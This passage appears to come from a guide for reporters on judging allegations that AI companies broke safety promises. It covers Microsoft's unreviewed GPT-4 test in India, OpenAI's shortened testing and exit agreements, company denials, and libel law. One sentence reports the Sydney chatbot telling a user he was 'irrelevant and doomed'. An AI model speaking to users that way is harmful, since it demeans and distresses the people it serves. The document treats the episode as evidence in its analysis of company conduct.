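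Reporters should also check the adverbs they use to describe a revision. According to Axios, the panel behind the July 2026 review for the Future of Life Institute called four companies' retreat from their pause commitments "moving the goalposts". Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) used a fair verb, "weaken", in its headline, but its summary said the companies had "quietly" backed away. "Quietly" is a separate factual claim, and it doesn't fit Anthropic's February change, which the company announced publicly.

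### When the company says it complied in substance

A company may argue that it achieved a procedure's purpose without following the procedure exactly. If a framework requires a meeting but the same people instead approve the release in a detailed written exchange, few readers would care that they never met. The defense gets weaker the more the purpose depends on the missing step.

OpenAI defended its hurried GPT-4o tests in this way. The Decoder reports that an anonymous company representative said OpenAI had done all the testing, but a reporter would need a list of the required tests to check that claim. According to the Sun Journal, OpenAI's framework called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and outside auditors if the risks were high enough. A reporter could ask how high the company had rated each risk before deciding which of these people it needed.

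A good outcome does not show compliance either. David Schizer, the nonprofit expert at the Musk trial, said a board could not accept the alleged conduct over GPT-4 Turbo even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice reported. The allegation remains unproven, but his reasoning is sound, because the purpose of a review is to learn whether a model is safe before people use it.

### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

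A company that denies the facts gives a reporter something to investigate. In a New York Times story by Kevin Roose on June 4, 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, said on the record that Microsoft had begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it ran jointly with OpenAI. He also said that when the board learned of the tests, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

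Kokotajlo gave his name, but his knowledge was second-hand. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, contradicted him, saying the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, described this as Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and noted Microsoft's denial. It summarized the charge as a release "without proper testing", although Kokotajlo had alleged a release without approval. A company can test a model thoroughly and still release it without approval, so the paraphrase would have let Microsoft respond about testing without addressing the alleged lack of approval.

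How much Shaw's denial should have counted depends on how specific it was. Suppose a reporter put the odds that Kokotajlo was right at 4 to 1. If companies issue a general denial 90% of the time when a charge is false and 60% of the time when it is true, a general denial lowers those odds to only about 2.7 to 1. A specific denial is riskier to make falsely. If companies issue one 90% of the time when a charge is false but only 20% of the time when it is true, the odds fall to about 0.9 to 1, slightly worse than even. On these figures, the Times was right to attribute the allegation to Kokotajlo rather than assert it as fact.

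Evidence that was public before the story ran gave reasons to press Shaw further. On November 23, 2022, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models".

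That statement described how the tests began and did not identify the model that users were talking to two years later. A reporter could have asked Shaw which model produced the answers posted on November 23, and whether anyone had checked the logs or only asked the Bing team what its members remembered.

Microsoft reversed its denial in June 2024, after the Times had published the story. Shaw acknowledged that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. He confirmed the main part of Kokotajlo's account, but not the claim that the board later did nothing.

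Later reports get this chronology wrong. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places Microsoft's confirmation after the New Yorker investigation of April 7, 2026, which is almost two years too late. The 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Windows Central summarized had already described the tested model as GPT-4. The date affects how readers judge Microsoft, because correcting a false denial within weeks is much better than letting it stand for two years. Nobody has shown that Shaw knew his first answer was wrong.

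Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both could be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership. The New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes describes the product in India as "an early version of ChatGPT", while Microsoft acknowledged using an early GPT-4 model in Bing. Microsoft's description is the better one for reporters to use, because the company had reason to check it and did not benefit from the admission.

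### What the missing approval proves

Microsoft's confirmation establishes that the board did not review the test, but it is less clear whether the company broke a public promise. Microsoft described the DSB publicly in its update for the Bletchley summit, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to October 26, 2023. That was eleven months after the user in India posted his complaint, so the test could not have broken a commitment made in that document.

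The test could have broken an internal rule. Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021 because they expected to need a comprehensive review before release. This is hard to reconcile with Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" in early 2023, and a reporter should ask what changed in between. The New Yorker calls the missing review "required" and reports that one employee called the episode "the breach". This suggests that at least one person inside OpenAI thought a rule applied. The text of any such rule, and the capability thresholds that triggered a review, would show whether one applied.

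The October 2023 update may be the better story. In it, Microsoft told the British government that it had "exercised this review process" with several models, including GPT-4. This could be literally true of GPT-4's main release, but an early version had already reached users in India without any such review, and a reader of the update would naturally assume that no version had. The omission is misleading whether or not Microsoft had promised anything in 2022.

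The charge against Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, is that he failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved test. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, heard about it from an employee as she left a board meeting. Hilton told the New Yorker that it "just was kind of completely ignored". A week before the Times story, Helen Toner had said publicly that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). Her statement makes it more plausible that he kept the directors uninformed about India, but it isn't evidence of which model Microsoft used there.

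### Documents and non-answers

A company's denial is worth more when it comes with documents, but the documents need checking too. The New Yorker reported that Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, had voted against the company's new profit-making structure, according to notes from the time, and that the company recorded his vote as an abstention. According to thezvi, OpenAI responded by supplying the minutes and saying that several employees remembered him abstaining. The employees' recollections are evidence, but the minutes add little because the allegation was that they recorded his vote incorrectly.

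If a critic alleged that someone had backdated the sign-off sheet for a safety review, the sheet would be weak evidence of when the review was approved. The file's history, or an email sent on the day of the sign-off, would be a better check.

Some replies don't address the claim at all. When the Times asked about the employees' concerns in June 2024, OpenAI praised its own record and welcomed "rigorous debate", while Google declined to comment. thezvi preferred Google's response, which is at least easier for readers to interpret, because a general statement can look like a denial when it follows a specific allegation. The reporter should therefore add a sentence such as "OpenAI did not say whether the board had approved the test".

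A company may have a good reason not to comment, such as a lawsuit or a confidentiality agreement with an outside tester, so its refusal is weak evidence that the allegation is true. The same applies to the labs' silence about the UK AISI. The company may still answer a narrower question. For example, a company that won't discuss a security test may confirm the date the test finished.

### What libel law requires

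Libel law limits what a newspaper can safely print after a company denies an allegation. In the United States, a company suing a news organization over a report on a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the report was false. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a 1991 case about altered quotations, the Supreme Court said that a report can contain minor errors and still be substantially true if its "gist" or "sting" is accurate.

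Kokotajlo's claim illustrates the rule. He referred to an unreleased version of GPT-4, and Microsoft later acknowledged a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The difference would hardly change anyone's opinion of Microsoft. By contrast, a report that Google had never published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would hurt Google's reputation more than the truth, which is that Google published one after 22 days.

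A company that sues over a false report may still lose. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials suing for libel must prove "actual malice", and it later extended this requirement to public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and has little to do with spite. A newspaper is reckless in this sense if it prints a story despite serious doubts about its truth. Courts do not treat every corporation as a public figure, but a leading AI company that campaigns on safety would probably count as one in a dispute about its safety promises.

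A denial alone does not prove actual malice. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court explained that denials are so common in public controversies that they hardly alert a conscientious reporter to a likely error. Otherwise, any company could stop a story by objecting to it. But in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper, concluding that it had deliberately avoided the truth when it failed to interview a key witness and did not listen to a recording that might have disproved its story.

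A denial from an AI company deserves more weight when it offers evidence a reporter can examine, which "This is inaccurate" does not. If the company says "We can show you the board's approval, dated the day before release," an editor who declines to look at it takes a serious risk.

English law is harder on publishers. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the publisher has to prove that the allegation was substantially true. A company can sue only if the report has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. A publisher that can't prove truth may still have a public interest defense if it shows that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that the publisher reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest.

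Whether the publisher asked for the company's side bears heavily on that belief. In *Reynolds v. Times Newspapers* (1999), the Sunday Times had accused the former Irish prime minister Albert Reynolds of misleading his parliament and left out his explanation. That omission was one of the main reasons the House of Lords refused to protect the article. The 2013 Act replaced the common-law defense considered in that case, but the UK Supreme Court said in *Serafin v. Malkiewicz* (2020) that courts will still consider whether a publisher invited comment. The Act also makes allowance for an accurate and impartial account of a dispute to which the company is a party, so letting the company answer is important for a story that reports accusations without endorsing them.

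American law does not require newspapers to print a reply. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida statute that gave political candidates a right to have one printed. Reporters give companies a chance to reply because it is fair and catches mistakes. To respond properly, the company needs the exact allegation, the wording of the promise and enough time to check its records. A request sent an hour before publication may satisfy a rule about seeking comment, but it is unlikely to produce a carefully checked answer.

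The reporter should print the substance of a denial near the allegation, and update the story if the company changes its answer. The Times could publish Kokotajlo's claim despite Shaw's denial because it attributed the claim, presented it as something employees believed, and included Microsoft's answer. If the paper had waited for Microsoft to confirm the claim, the company might never have had a reason to check its answer again.

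## Which stories were well supported and which were not

Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's test in India rested on one man's second-hand knowledge, but the main part of it was true. Eight people described OpenAI's safety testing to the Financial Times in April 2025, but it is still hard to tell from their accounts whether the company broke a promise. How well a story supports an accusation depends less on the number of sources than on what each one knew and whether anyone had documents.

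### What signed documents proved about OpenAI's exit terms

The clearest example of documentary proof comes from two stories that did not involve a safety promise. In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces passages in which she wrote that she had seen the agreement, and that it barred them for life from criticizing OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

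Sam Altman replied on X on May 18 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the exit papers should not have contained the provision. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Four days later Piper published documents relevant to this last statement. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed incorporation papers on April 10, 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Piper found several passages in them that gave the company near-arbitrary power over that equity. An OpenAI separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, which Hasnain quotes in a reading log, required departing employees with vested units to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units".

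Altman's signature predates his denial by 13 months, so nobody could have created the papers to embarrass him, and readers could examine them. But they do not prove that he lied. A chief executive can sign corporate papers without reading every clause, and "this" in his denial might have meant how staff used the terms against departing employees. The letter is harder for Kwon to explain, because it stated the condition plainly. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me".

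Piper cautiously concluded that the signatures "complicate" the executives' claim not to have known. Gizmodo and Quartz wrote, in identical sentences, that the documents "suggest Altman did know", so treating them as two confirmations would count one article twice.

The documents also did not contradict Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity. They showed only that the company had the power to do so. But Piper found evidence of pressure. In two cases she reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days. When one former employee declined to sign and sought a lawyer's advice, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it.

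### A decline in testing, or a broken promise

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the story had eight sources, all "familiar with the matter". At least one of them had worked on testing the unreleased o3 model, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, so the newspaper had a firsthand source.

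This was good evidence of a decline. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that testers had spent six months on GPT-4. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it made the White House commitments, and neither those nor the Seoul commitments set a minimum testing time, so the decline alone does not show that OpenAI broke a promise.

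Tests can take less time without being worse. OpenAI said it had automated some of them, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The best evidence against this defense is a claim, reported by Windows Central, that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is right, a few days might not be enough to find similar capabilities in a stronger model. This claim matters more than any other in the story to whether the shorter tests were adequate, but it came from only one person.

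After the rushed evaluation of GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company had committed to allocating more time for future evaluations, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal. GPT-4o's evaluations had taken one week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some evaluators had less than a week in April 2025, so testing time appears to have decreased despite the commitment.

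That would have been a better basis for alleging a breach than anything in the White House text, but it would still have needed more reporting. The Post paraphrased Held, so her exact words are unknown. She may have meant only the new protocol for catastrophic risks, and the later sources may have been describing other tests. A reporter could have asked OpenAI about the earlier statement and how long the same evaluations had taken for o3. Windows Central retold the GPT-4o episode in its article about the new report but did not mention Held's commitment.

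OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times story. It also revised its safety framework that week and said it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The new framework governs later models, so it can't show whether OpenAI had kept its earlier promises about testing.

### Accusations that rested on one person

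The Financial Times identified one specific commitment. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training on specialized data. Such tests could show, for instance, how much a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

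Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the same argument under his own name in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to testing such versions, but wrote that its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. OpenAI had promised in its December 2023 Preparedness Framework to evaluate versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse as well as base models.

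Adler's claim rested only on his own analysis of OpenAI's published safety reports, so anyone could check it without relying on his memory. His years at the company helped him know what to look for. The Financial Times did not independently confirm his claim by citing the o3-mini report, because Adler had also worked from OpenAI's published reports.

One commenter objected that a model's most capable version does not exist at release, since people later build tools that extend what the model can do. This is a fair criticism of Adler's title, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI, which had promised to test fine-tuned versions that it could make itself.

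The claim that OpenAI did not test fine-tuned versions of o1 and o3-mini has held up fairly well. OpenAI told the Financial Times that no standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practices. If it had run the tests, it would more naturally have said so. When OpenAI revised its framework days later, Adler pointed out that the new version had no general requirement to test fine-tuned versions. That change came too late to excuse missing tests of o1 or o3-mini. But missing results do not prove that nobody ran the tests, and no one with access to OpenAI's records has publicly settled the question.

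By contrast, outsiders had no way to check Kokotajlo's second-hand charge about India. Even first-hand accounts have limits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave his account of being fired on a podcast in June 2024. thezvi noted that this was only one side of the story and that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. Aschenbrenner could report what his managers told him, but not what they said to each other. His account was about his firing, so it could not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a safety commitment.

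### Ten stories compared

The table lists the stories in order of publication. The numbers of anonymous people are for each story as a whole.

| Story | Was the promise quoted or linked? | Was its meaning examined? | Evidence of the conduct | Company's answer | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI access (Politico, April 2024) | Attributed to Sunak, without a link to the text | Hardly | Four anonymous people | Anthropic and Meta cited practical difficulties | The institute had tested at least three models before launch by January 2025 |
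| Exit agreements (Vox, May 2024) | No safety promise at issue | Does not apply | Signed documents and former employees | Altman apologized and said he had not known | OpenAI said it was releasing former employees from some terms |
| 20% of compute (Kahn, May 2024) | Quoted | Yes, through one source | Half a dozen anonymous people and Leike's posts | None | Four people put the team's share at 1–2%, and OpenAI claimed a broader promise |
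| GPT-4 in India (New York Times, June 2024) | Approval process described | No | One named person with second-hand knowledge | Microsoft denied it | Microsoft confirmed the main part that month |
| GPT-4o testing (Washington Post, July 2024) | Paraphrased | No | Three anonymous people, with the week confirmed by OpenAI's representative | The time was enough | No public record of whether the results could have changed the launch |
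| Fine-tuned tests (Adler, early 2025) | Described | Yes | Public reports, analyzed by one named person | No standard requires fine-tuning | OpenAI revised the framework |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Fortune, April 2025) | Cited, without the disputed clause | Scope yes, deadline no | Missing public document | The report was "forthcoming" | First card after 22 days, fuller one after 34 |
| Testing time (Financial Times, April 2025) | One commitment described | Little | Eight anonymous people and public reports | Automation had made testing faster | OpenAI released o3 five days later |
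| Mythos 5.1 (Financial Times, September 2026) | None alleged | Does not apply | Anonymous people | None to ITPro | Reports of a second refusal |
| SB 53 risk tiers (Forlini, September 2026) | Paraphrased too firmly | Mostly the watchdog's reading | Public system cards | "Confident" it had complied | Still unknown whether OpenAI assigned the tiers |

The stories are generally stronger on what the company did than on what it had promised. This is odd, because most of the promises were public, while the conduct often took weeks of calls to uncover. Kahn's story on compute balances the two best. He quoted the pledge, reported how many ways there were to calculate it, and had several sources who knew what the team received. Fortune's story on Gemini had even better proof of the conduct, a missing document, but did not examine the deadline.

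British lawmakers' later criticism of Google helps in assessing that omission. The lawmakers asked the company to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name every outside tester and the exact testing dates, Fortune (2025) reported. These requests suggest that Google's existing commitments did not clearly require all of this, because otherwise the lawmakers would only have had to ask it to comply.

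Later reports on Mythos 5.1 added evidence of what Anthropic did but did not identify a promise it had broken. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on September 25 that Anthropic had declined for the second time within a month to submit a model to the British institute. A second refusal makes a change of practice more likely than a one-off decision.

### Why the number of sources misleads

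Only one of Kahn's half-dozen sources said that OpenAI had never given the Superalignment team a clear way to calculate the 20%, yet how much the other evidence proves depends on that claim. Describing the whole story as "based on six sources" would have hidden its most uncertain point.

The Washington Post's harshest quotation about GPT-4o's tests came from only one of its three sources. The Financial Times had eight sources, but the most widely repeated word from its story, "reckless", came from one tester. City AM put the word in its headline, though nobody had counted how many of the other seven would have used it.

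In the New York Times story about India, the gap between the number of people raising concerns and the number of witnesses was even wider. Kokotajlo was the only source readers had for the claim about an unapproved test. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind had signed an open letter about their inability to raise concerns, according to Platformer, which complained that they offered few details. The thirteen signatures are good evidence that employees were worried, but they don't support the claim about the test.

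Editors can avoid the problem by listing every factual claim in a draft, along with who knows it and how. The claim that a company broke its promise usually needs several entries, because the person who knows how long a test took may know nothing about the company's commitments. If the conclusion depends on an entry with only one source, the reporter should say so where that claim appears in the story, and not just describe the sources as a group.

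### Whether single-source claims should run at all

Some editors would refuse to print any accusation that has only one source, which is reasonable. One person can misremember, misunderstand or lie, and readers have no second account to compare. A company also has trouble answering an anonymous person whose evidence it cannot see, and other outlets may repeat the accusation long after someone has corrected it.

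A ban on single-source accusations also keeps out true ones. Suppose a newspaper receives 20 such accusations and each is 80% likely to be true. Refusing them all keeps out about 16 true accusations and four false ones, so the ban is the better policy only if a false accusation does more than four times as much harm as a true one does good. If each accusation is only 60% likely to be true, the ban keeps out about 12 true ones and eight false ones, and the threshold falls to one and a half times.

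Readers are much less likely to take a false accusation as established if the newspaper attributes it to a named person, explains how that person knows, and includes the company's denial. The Times did this with Kokotajlo's claim, which a complete ban would have kept out of the paper.

Requiring a second witness would also make it almost impossible to report misconduct that only two people witnessed, however credible the source. For example, if an executive misleads a colleague in a private conversation about a safety review, the colleague may be the only person willing to describe it.

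Still, the India case does not prove that single-source claims are usually right. People remember it because Microsoft confirmed it, while claims that nobody can confirm tend to drop out of the news. The sensible rule is to be strict about anonymous second-hand claims and more flexible about named, first-hand or checkable ones. If an anonymous employee has heard that a lab skipped a required test, a reporter has good reason to keep looking, but not enough evidence for a headline that the lab broke its promise.

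A single source can also support a headline if the headline attributes the claim to that source. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, and ended the headline with "says former researcher". A reporter can check departures name by name, and Goldman did not present them as a broken promise.

### How repeated stories lose their qualifiers

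Outlets that repeat an exclusive without interviewing new people or finding new documents add no evidence, and they often leave out the details readers need to judge the original.

The qualifiers started to disappear in Fortune's own story about compute. Kahn's opening paragraph correctly described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's "then-available" computing resources, but the caption under the photograph of Altman omitted "then-available", so the pledge seemed to cover a fifth of whatever computing resources the company had.

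Shacknews' *OpenAI reportedly failed to keep promise to control potentially dangerous AI* went further. The article mentions neither the number of Kahn's sources nor the lack of a clear metric, and it omits the source who disagreed about when the shortage began. It also describes the sources as people "at the company", although Kahn had said only that they were familiar with the team's work. The headline also changes the promise. OpenAI had pledged computing power for research on controlling superintelligent AI. No such system existed in 2024, so nobody could have concluded then that OpenAI had failed to control one.

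Quartz's short summary of the same story was much more careful. It reported that one person had described the missing metric, gave two of the possible schedules, and noted that someone disputed the timing of the shortage. But it left out "secured to date". Lawfare also left out that phrase and wrote that OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its computing resources "to the team", when the company had dedicated them to a research problem.

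The Financial Times report also lost detail when other outlets repeated it. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) attributed the finding to the newspaper but did not mention how many people it had interviewed. Both that article and Windows Central reported that testing had become faster, but neither mentioned the commitment to test fine-tuned models, which was the part of the story that came closest to alleging a broken promise.

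A second outlet's version of a story adds more when that outlet contacts sources itself. Quartz asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate reply. ITPro asked both Anthropic and the British government about the Financial Times report on Mythos 5.1. The government's reply gave readers new information from someone in a position to know, though it did not confirm the original story.
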